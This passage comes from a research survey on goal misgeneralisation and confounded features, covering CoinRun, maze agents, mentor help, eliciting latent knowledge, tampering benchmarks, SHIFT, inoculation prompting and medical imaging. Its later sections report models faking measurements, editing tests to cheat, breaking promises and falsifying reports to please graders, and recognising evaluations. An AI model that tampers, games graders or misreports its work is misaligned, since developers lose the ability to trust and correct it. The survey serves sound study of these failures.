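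Subtracting a baseline is reasonable, since a policy that ignores the coin still gets it more than half the time. But the ratio is very sensitive to the baseline, because the standard agent's gain is so small. The same two agents would have shown a twelve-fold improvement if the random policy had scored 58%, and a 2.4-fold improvement if it had scored 50%. The random policy also does nothing to avoid monsters. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent's extra 3.63 points may come from avoiding hazards and not getting stuck. If so, the standard agent's 59.13% is the better baseline, and the ACE agent's gain is 12.57 points.

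Langosco and colleagues' scores aren't directly comparable with those of Armstrong and colleagues, who note that the two sets look quite different. They report that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed that it used a different baseline but considered the newer scoring reasonable.

### Whether this solved the problem

The scores in the paper, subtitled *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, are good evidence that the ACE agent had learned to seek the coin. With 50,000 test levels, chance differences between levels are far too small to explain a gain of 12.57 points. The ACE agent also went back for the coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

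It is hard to tell how close the ACE agent's 71.70% is to a solution. Armstrong and colleagues don't report results for an agent trained on the true reward in levels with displaced coins, so we don't know how many coins an agent with the right goal could get. The ACE agent may have missed the rest because its reward function was inaccurate, or because it headed for the coin and died on the way. An accuracy figure for the reward function alone would help separate these causes, but the paper gives only sample images.

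The paper also lacks a control agent that practised in the new levels for the same 100,000 steps while still being rewarded for going right. Practice alone probably explains little of the gain, since 100,000 steps is only 0.05% of the standard agent's training. A more serious gap is that the paper gives only one score for each agent, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Later experiments with mazes, described below, show that the random seed alone can change which goal an agent pursues.

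Armstrong and colleagues say that the agent uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the exploration, but the person who picks the coin image supplies the one bit of information that the training levels lacked. Asking for that bit is sensible, but the prudent agent is a fairer test of what ACE can do without it. That agent achieved 61% of the ACE agent's gain over the baseline. Averaging suits CoinRun because an agent can often pursue both goals in one level. It would not help with two goals that directly oppose each other, as Armstrong had conceded to Filan.

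This ACE was proprietary and undisclosed, so other researchers could not check the result or tell how much the method relied on choices made for this game. The ACE that Daniels and colleagues later published handles only images and text.

### How others received the result

Aligned AI described the result less cautiously in its press release than in its paper. It said it was the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark, although Langosco and colleagues had set no pass mark for it. The company also said that ACE notices the changed levels and works out that it should get the coin, "just as a human would", but did not mention the human choice.

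Kahn (2023), reporting for *Fortune*, was more careful, writing that the method could overcome a common problem "if it holds up in real-world testing". But Kahn also left out the human choice and wrote that ACE tests which of its hypotheses best fits the new data. Without rewards, the new data can't show which goal the designers intended. The article attributes the 59% score to the previous best AI software, but it came from a standard agent that Aligned AI had trained for comparison. Armstrong told Kahn that progress was already good with half of the 50 exploration levels, and that the company wanted ACE to find the right objective at the first unfamiliar example.

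Readers of Armstrong's post about the experiment asked what ACE was and how it could work without extensive pretraining or knowledge of the domain. One reader also doubted that the problem matters for the most dangerous systems, arguing that an AI capable of doing science would notice that two goals fit its past rewards equally well, then try each one or ask a person. Trying each goal wouldn't help in CoinRun, because the new levels give no reward information, so the system would have to ask. The argument also assumes that a system that saw the ambiguity would want to resolve it in its designers' favour, but training may already have fixed its goal.

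### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which suggested that agents generalise by colour more than by shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half of the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours, used small mazes without dead ends, and cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes. This let them train more than 1,000 agents.

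In the first experiment, 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line and others chose the gem. Nearly all could still reach an object competently.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the split to the way computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that uses the red channel can see the yellow gem but not a green line. An agent that uses the green channel can see both, and such agents seem to have preferred the line. The apparent preference for shape therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of channel. An agent's choice between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in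 its choice between the yellow gem and a red line, so the channel was important but not the only factor.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still being highly capable. Agents with the same training can follow different features, as Reynolds's two pigeons did, but someone who tested only a few of these agents would almost certainly have missed this behaviour.

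In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents in mazes, some on one goal object and others on two in succession, then tested them on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They found that shape generally mattered more than colour. The objects and image size differed from those in the earlier experiments, so there is probably no general answer to whether agents follow colour or shape.

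Their larger question was whether an agent's training history predicts its later choices. They model an object's value as the sum of the values of its features, with some features learned faster than others. In a simplified version, training on an object raises its value to a fixed target, here 1, and each feature gains value in proportion to the square of its learning weight. If shape has a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1, training on a red cross makes the cross shape worth 4/5 and red worth 1/5, so the agent would prefer a black cross to a red ring.

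The same model explains why early goals affect later ones. If the agent next trains on a black cross, the shape already supplies 0.8 of the target, leaving only 0.2 to learn. Black gets a fifth of that, or 0.04, but would get 0.2 if the agent had trained only on the black cross. In Brown and Young's agents, a feature the agent already valued likewise hindered learning about a new one. A designer might therefore teach the intended feature first, in levels where nothing else predicts the reward.

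The full model has 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a fairly small effect overall. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed and argue that the many similar training histories make up for this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's rare cases are a reason to want repeated runs as well.

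### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If conflicting levels exist but are rare, a training method could look for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding them by their regret, which is the most reward any agent could get in a level minus the reward the agent gets.

Suppose that the cheese gives a reward of 1 and lies away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may leave this mouse unchanged. But in a level where the cheese is away from the corner, the mouse's regret (the reward it loses) can be as high as 1. An adversary that chooses the levels with the most regret will keep choosing such levels until the mouse learns to seek the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues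 prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small tolerance of the lowest possible, its reward on any mixture of the available levels is within the same tolerance of the best possible.

The tests used three mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third, adapted from Langosco and colleagues, rewarded the mouse for opening chests with keys. There were more chests than keys in training but fewer in the test, so a mouse that had learned to value keys would waste time there collecting spare ones.

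With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% of levels to be conflicting ones to succeed in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower rates. The best one, which could edit levels and used the highest possible reward in each to calculate regret, did well in all three mazes at every rate above zero, down to 0.001%. Without that figure, the method had to estimate regret from the best score so far. In the chest maze, high scores on conflicting levels were rare, so the estimates were too low, and the method did worse than ordinary training.

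A method that only replays levels cannot find conflicting levels if there are none. A version that could create them by editing did succeed. However, every version also needs the true reward in those levels, which is easy to supply in a game whose code already rewards the cheese wherever it is. These methods don't help when the designers have no reliable way to score the new situation. Armstrong and colleagues addressed that case by asking a person.

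### Asking for help during the game

An agent could also ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent with the coin at the right and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then let the expert choose the first agent's next move whenever the first agent was uncertain, which they measured from the probabilities that agent assigned to its possible actions.

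Letting the agent ask an expert for help was useful, even when it rarely asked. But the uncertainty measures triggered requests mostly at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. Shah and colleagues' image networks were similarly confident about conflicting images. An anomaly detector trained on the agent's observations did better than the uncertainty measures, but only about as well as asking at random. Random requests probably worked because they were spread over the whole level, so the expert had a chance to steer the agent before it missed the coin.

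Trinh and colleagues trained switching policies directly on levels with displaced coins to see how much better an agent could do. At each step, these policies selected either the first agent or the expert to act. A policy using the screen image switched to the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One using the first agent's internal features switched 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges.

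Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's network may not represent the coin at all. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin made no difference to the critic, though a decoder like the one Kirichenko and colleagues used would test this more directly. If the network doesn't represent the coin, no method that relies only on the agent's internal features can detect a displaced coin. ACE worked from game frames, which still show the coin. Both switching policies got more coins than the expert did alone, so an agent trained on the true reward would be a useful comparison for ACE but not an upper limit.

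*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments. Its version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels, not the position of the coin, so it tests help with unfamiliar hazards more than help with a mistaken goal. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, was again among the strongest. Switching policies that were trained with access to the expert and the test levels did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments.

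## Experiments with language models

In the tests described so far, a person could show which feature was intended by labelling a conflicting example, because anyone can see that a cow is standing on sand or that an agent has run past a coin. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which people would label the conflicting examples wrongly.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI system protects a diamond by operating a vault too complicated for its owners to understand. A network called the predictor takes the current camera view and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan that tampers with the camera or swaps the diamond for a fake can also produce a video in which the diamond looks safe. The predictor probably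 couldn't predict such a video correctly without representing the tampering internally. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a second output on the same network, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

People can write reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would match all of those answers. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal record into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, this reporter locates the diamond and outputs "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator instead predicts what a person would conclude from the video and outputs that. The two reporters differ only on plans that would fool a person. The intended feature is the truth, and the spurious feature is what a person would believe.

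Collecting a few more labels doesn't help. If someone watches a convincing fake and labels it "safe", they give the same answer as the human simulator, so training on that label favours the wrong reporter. Mistakes in the original training answers also favour the human simulator, because it copies them.

The remaining option is to change what the training process favors. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or depend closely on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could also earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers would vary more without being more truthful. Christiano and colleagues look for a strategy that works even in the worst case, so they count one plausible failure against a proposal,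 however unlikely it is. Such counterexamples don't establish how often a proposal would fail in practice.

### Measurements that can be faked

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned the diamond story into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets in which several measurements usually indicate whether an outcome occurred, but something can interfere with all of them.

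| Dataset | What the classifier should detect | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in a vault after some Python code runs | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | Code built only from 29 easy templates |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really makes its profit target | What an auditor would find from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Stories in simple language with fewer variations |
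| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Whether an edited version contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | A restricted set of conditions and edits |
| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | The results of 5 to 10 test cases | Functions of four lines or fewer |

In the trusted examples, every measurement equals the truth. For function correctness, Roger and colleagues ensured this by removing short functions that passed some tests despite being wrong. A classifier that predicts "all the measurements are positive" therefore fits the trusted data as well as one that predicts the truth.

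The two differ in some of the untrusted examples. In the diamond dataset, 40% of the untrusted examples are real positives, where the diamond is present and all the measurements are positive. Another 10% are fake positives, where the diamond is gone but all the measurements are still positive, so the mix rate is about 0.1. In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine reading and the printed description.

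Classifiers are evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

One of the strongest methods uses failed attempts at tampering. If the robber fakes the hardness but not the shine, the measurements disagree, which suggests that something odd happened. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict all the measurements. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to tell examples with disagreeing measurements from trusted examples. According to this probe, fake positives should resemble failed tampering more than real positives do.

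This probe did best on the stories, where some classifiers trained on trusted examples scored well below 0.5 because they tended to rank the fakes above the real positives. On the text properties, it beat the simplest methods but did much worse than a probe trained on true labels. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest ones. Roger and colleagues point out that the last two datasets contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence. The models were also poor at predicting the test results in the function dataset, so they may not have represented the truth well enough for any method to find it.

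Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on the diamond and story datasets. They gave both methods the labelled trusted examples and used the untrusted ones as an unlabelled pool, ignoring their measurements. The evidence probe still did best, with AUROCs of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds. On the stories, it did worse than the probe but much better than the simple baselines. DivDis beat those baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE.

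This is a good result for ACE, because the probe relies on the untrusted measurements. If a system never made a failed attempt, the probe would have nothing to learn from, but ACE might still work. However, Daniels and colleagues tried only two of the four datasets, and Roger and colleagues' methods had already worked fairly well on those two. Daniels and colleagues also used an assumed mix rate of 0.1, which is close to the actual rate of fake positives, and a user might not know the actual rate.

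ACE also doesn't require a person to say which head is right. Tampering in this benchmark makes failure look like success, so Daniels and colleagues used the one-directional version of the loss, in which the truth classifier answers "no" whenever the heads conflict. This partly solves the problem of unreliable labels, but only where tampering always works in the same direction. Roger and colleagues included some stories in which an outsider tries to make a successful AI look like a failure, and always answering "no" when the heads conflict would give the wrong answer if the outsider succeeded.

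The untrusted examples are also generally harder than the trusted ones, even where nobody has tampered with anything, so the two heads could learn to disagree about difficult inputs instead of fake ones. Daniels and colleagues suggest methods that make the model represent the two sets more similarly.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to make a classifier use the intended feature without any examples, labelled or unlabelled, in which the two features conflicted. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, and kept only male professors and female nurses for training, so gender and profession predicted each other perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

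The experiment used a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. After ordinary training, the classifier got 61.9% of the professions right, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Half the test biographies conflict, so it must have been right on about 99% of the agreeing biographies and followed gender on about 75% of the conflicting ones.

Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any given text. Marks and colleagues calculated which features contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies and found 67. A person then looked at the passages that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, mostly because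 they concerned gender. Marks and colleagues set those 55 features to zero.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Probe restricted to a list of named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
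| 55 neurons removed using the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the dependence on gender. The retraining used the same confounded biographies. With most of the information about gender gone, the classifier now learned profession from those labels, and it did about as well as one trained on balanced data.

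In the CLEVR-Hans experiments, Stammer and colleagues also had a person rule out an attribute, but their system started with a table of attributes that the experimenters had chosen. Here the autoencoders found the features without anyone listing gender in advance. The language model's individual neurons were almost impossible to interpret, so Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used them.

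The task may have been too easy to show that any of these techniques was necessary. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports results from a simpler approach, deleting the pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training. A classifier on the first layer of Pythia-70M reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% for the worst group. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, the figure was 86.5%. The post also tests the 55 removed features in two groups. Removing only the 10 that occur immediately after the words enter the model gave 85.6%, and removing only the other 45 gave 84%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from features that respond to particular words.

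A commenter on the post accepts that simpler methods match SHIFT on this task. The commenter also questions an obvious defence of SHIFT, that word deletion would fail on harder problems while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail. Tests of SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses have not shown that it would work on harder problems.

Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) applies a similar intervention to the model's internal activity during training. The Alignment Forum post lists it among follow-ups with promising results on more complex data, but describes the settings as still fairly artificial. The post calls for using such methods to separate concepts that matter more for safety, such as doing what a person wants and doing what looks good to that person.

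A person would find features for "true" and "people would believe this" much harder to sort than features for gender and profession. A feature that responds to words like "she" and "her" is easy to recognise, but the features for "true" and "people would believe this" might be active on almost the same passages, so reading those passages would give little help in telling them apart. Inspection may be more promising in the diamond example, since a classifier that only needs to know where the diamond is shouldn't depend on whether the camera is working.

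### Two habits in every answer

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) confounded two features of a model's outputs, rather than its inputs. They rewrote the answers to short maths problems so that every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning (further training) on these answers, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capital letters even for ordinary requests unrelated to maths.

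Suppose that the designer wants the capitals but not the Spanish. Tan and colleagues left the training answers unchanged and put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" in front of each example. They then tested the model without that sentence. It almost never answered in Spanish, but it still often used capitals. When the sentence mentioned capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but almost never used capitals.

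The two habits occur together in every training example, but the ambiguity differs from that of the cows and camels. A classifier that relies on the background gets every training label right in that case, whereas a model that wrote in capitals but in English would get these training answers wrong. The data don't settle when to use each habit. When the prompt includes the sentence telling the model to answer in Spanish, the training answers fit both "always answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to". The two rules lead to different answers when that sentence is removed.

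Tan and colleagues think the model tends to learn the narrower rule because it can already follow the instruction. With the sentence in place, a Spanish answer is already likely, so training does little to change the model's general behaviour. Capitals are still unlikely, so the model has to learn them. Measurements during the training of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, fit this account. When the sentence mentioned Spanish, English answers in capitals quickly became very likely under a neutral prompt, while the probability of Spanish answers without capitals soon stopped rising.

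They used the same method on a less artificial problem. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow rule about code and a broad one about being malicious. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the examples greatly reduced the bad behaviour elsewhere, and the models still learned to write insecure code. A more specific prompt, which described the model's code as often containing a subtle error, also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the error did not.

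The method has some limitations. Naming Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn to write in capital letters less strongly, though this didn't happen with Qwen, and Tan and colleagues don't know why. Small changes in wording mattered too, and prompts that mentioned malice worked better than ones that mentioned only evil. The unwanted trait also remained in the model, since some test prompts that merely referred to the security of code brought the misaligned answers back. A test that uses only neutral prompts can therefore make the traits look more cleanly separated than they are.

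### What the grader wants and what the developers want

Reinforcement learning gives a language model a reward when an automated grader accepts its output. The model could learn to do what its developers intend, or it could learn to predict what the grader will accept and produce that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Both tendencies lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

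Graders make mistakes, so no one can be sure that this correlation was complete in the training of a real model. A photo of a cow on sand counts against a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows, but when a grader rewards something the developers did not want, the model that follows the grader gets the higher reward. If developers add new situations to the training set, the grader scores those as well, so a model that predicts the grader correctly still does well. This makes it hard to apply the usual remedy for an unwanted shortcut, which is to add examples where the shortcut fails.

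To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a matching set with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. If a model follows the grader, its behaviour should change when the grader's supposed preference changes.

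The first experiments used matters of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Let p be how often the model uses double quotes when the documents say that the grader wants them and the developers don't, and let q be how often it uses them when the preferences are swapped. The measure is

Δ = log [ p / (1 − p) ] − log [ q / (1 − q) ]

A positive value means that the model's behavior favors the grader. The measure uses logarithms because the frequency of a habit that is already nearly universal or nearly absent can change by only a few percentage points.

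The documents have to mention both authorities. In early experiments that mentioned only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents in which European law favoured a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. Stating that the two authorities disagree prevents this inference.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the grader and users conflicted. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and this version had learned its role least well, so the result may not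 be an error in the measure. A change in Δ between two related models is therefore easier to interpret than a single value.

They then measured four checkpoints, or saved stages, from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to follow the grader over every other authority grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Its choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, one would expect those choices to change as well. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

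In an experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then complete a coding task that required the tool. The documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or vice versa.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
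| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time under one set of beliefs, so a developer who saw only that figure would think it honest. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report. The documents themselves made the early checkpoint break its promise less often under both sets of beliefs. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent.

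Another comparison used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so at least the first model had learned something broader than how to edit a test file.

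The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the experiments used short programming tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, and a value near zero in a future model could mean either that the model wasn't seeking reward or just that it hadn't absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. Still, opposite beliefs produced opposite behaviour on identical tasks, which is hard to explain unless the late checkpoint was using its beliefs about the grader.

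### When an instruction can name the intended concept

A pretrained language model usually has both of the confounded concepts, and words for them, before the experiment begins, whereas an image network that starts from random weights has to learn its concept of a cow from the labels. Already having both concepts can make the problem much easier. The gender features in Pythia-70M came from its general training, and removing them left enough information about professions for the same labels to work.

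In a further experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on answers that were both Spanish and in capitals, with one of these sentences in front. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit mention of Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an explicit mention of capitals, although the model had learned both associations in the same way. A name can thus stand in for a concept the model has learned to associate with it, but not reliably. Testing only "You are Bob" would have overstated how well this works.

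Petryk and colleagues in effect told an image model which feature to use by supplying phrases about birds or landscapes. Telling a language model which feature to use may not avoid the problem, because training also rewarded following instructions, so the reason for following them can be confounded too. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, while accompanying data showed that a grader would reward even ones. The model gave an even number. They chose this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

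In another transcript, a model faced a stated conflict between users and graders. It sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that choice, and its answer was the one an honest assistant would give. GPT-5.5 likewise treated such a conflict as a test and wrote the code the users wanted. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the conflicting preferences in training documents rather than in the prompt, where a capable model can recognise them as part of an evaluation.

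Reading the model's reasoning helps only sometimes. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. For the diamond in the vault, the same difficulty applies even to the most direct instruction, to say what really happened. A reporter that translates honestly would obey this instruction, but one that has learned what people accept as an honest answer would also obey it on every example that people can check.

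## Confounding in data nobody designed

In most of the experiments so far, researchers created the confounding deliberately, by pairing zeros with cars or deleting the exceptions from a benchmark. Accidental cases are harder to count, because held-out data do not reveal a complete correlation. Someone has to inspect the model or test it on different data to find the problem. The best-documented accidental cases may therefore be those where the correlation had exceptions.

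### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a thin tube visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined how these drains affect a classifier trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions.

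A radiologist reviewing the classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The table gives the classifier's AUROC for telling cases with drains, and cases without, from X-rays that show no pneumothorax. It also gives the classifier's positive predictive value, the share of its positive answers that are right.

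| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The overall AUROC was 0.87, close to the published result for this type of model. But the classifier did worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who most needed a diagnosis because the condition can kill them. Patients with a drain are already being treated, and their pneumothorax is usually benign.

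The correlation was strong but incomplete. A classifier that detected only drains would miss a fifth of the pneumothoraces and score about 0.5 on those without drains. This one scored 0.77, so it must also have learned something about collapsed lungs. Part of the gap may also be because cases without drains are harder to see or less accurately labelled.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence that classifiers use the drain. On another collection, CheXpert, pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women, and drains were not equally common in the two groups. When the researchers balanced the data by drain, the performance gap was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that reliance on drains caused much of the gap.

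The labels may contribute to this reliance. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the CXR14 labels were taken from radiology reports without checking each image, and that some images taken after treatment have positive labels. If the lung had already re-expanded in such an image, a classifier that relied on the drain would match the label, while one that correctly classified the lung would be marked wrong.

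Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the weakness automatically. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features and compared the groups' error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. A person would still have to look at the two groups to see how they differed. The technique also did not clearly separate known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays.

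### The Uber crash in Arizona

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Kahn writes in the *Fortune* article about Aligned AI's CoinRun result that Uber's training data had shown pedestrians only in crosswalks, so the software had learned to identify crosswalks instead of people. That would be complete confounding with a fatal result, but the article gives no source for the claim.

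The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a more complicated account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms.

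The NTSB states that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design made no allowance for jaywalking. This explanation concerns the system's design, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which covers the sensors and software in detail, contains nothing about the training data.

The NTSB's technical account describes a rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks. The system assigned them no goal, but it could predict their path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Uber's engineers evidently expected the software to recognise people there, though the rule doesn't prove that it could. Kahn's version remains possible, but the account does not support it.

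Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software. The company reported that the newer version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, but it also had other changes, so the simulation does not isolate the cause of the improvement.

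### Tanks, wolves and insects

The tank detector that supposedly learned the weather has even less evidence behind it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story from several decades. They differ on whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether the sun was shining on the tanks or on the empty forest, and how the mistake was discovered. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a legend in a 1992 article, which is one of the earliest versions in print. Later writers who cite a source always cite another retelling rather than a report of the experiment.

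The story probably grew out of a question at a conference. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk from about fifty years earlier on a network trained to detect tanks in photographs. He had suggested from the audience that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not mention any test that confirmed this. The talk may have concerned work that Kanal and Randall published in 1964. Their group's image processing removed overall brightness, so their system may have been unable to make this mistake.

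Another standard example, wolves in snow, comes from a real classifier, but its makers trained it badly on purpose. They wanted to see whether people would notice the fault when shown which parts of the image it used.

The same article quotes a better example from Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose project used photographs of 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that differed from day to day. The resulting classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the pixels it used showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects.

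This short personal account gives no figures, but it shows how complete confounding can arise by accident. If every photography session contains only one class, anything that identifies the session also identifies the class. Dietterich advises randomising the order of collection even when you don't know what might go wrong.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that such failures are real but not especially common. Developers now usually pretrain image networks on varied photographs, and often alter brightness and colour at random during training. The paper also argues that if confounded data regularly made deployed systems useless, people would have plenty of true stories to tell. This is reasonable for complete failures, but the chest X-rays show that a model can perform respectably on average and still fail an important group.

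### Tumours at an unfamiliar hospital

Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on field data from Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue. The task is to tell tumours from normal tissue at a hospital that contributed no labelled images. They had 455,954 labelled images from other hospitals and 600,030 unlabelled images from a hospital absent from the labelled set. DivDis was 90.4% accurate. The next best method, NoisyStudent, which trains a network on another network's labels, reached 86.7%. Four other methods that used unlabelled data scored between 67.7% and 77.9%.

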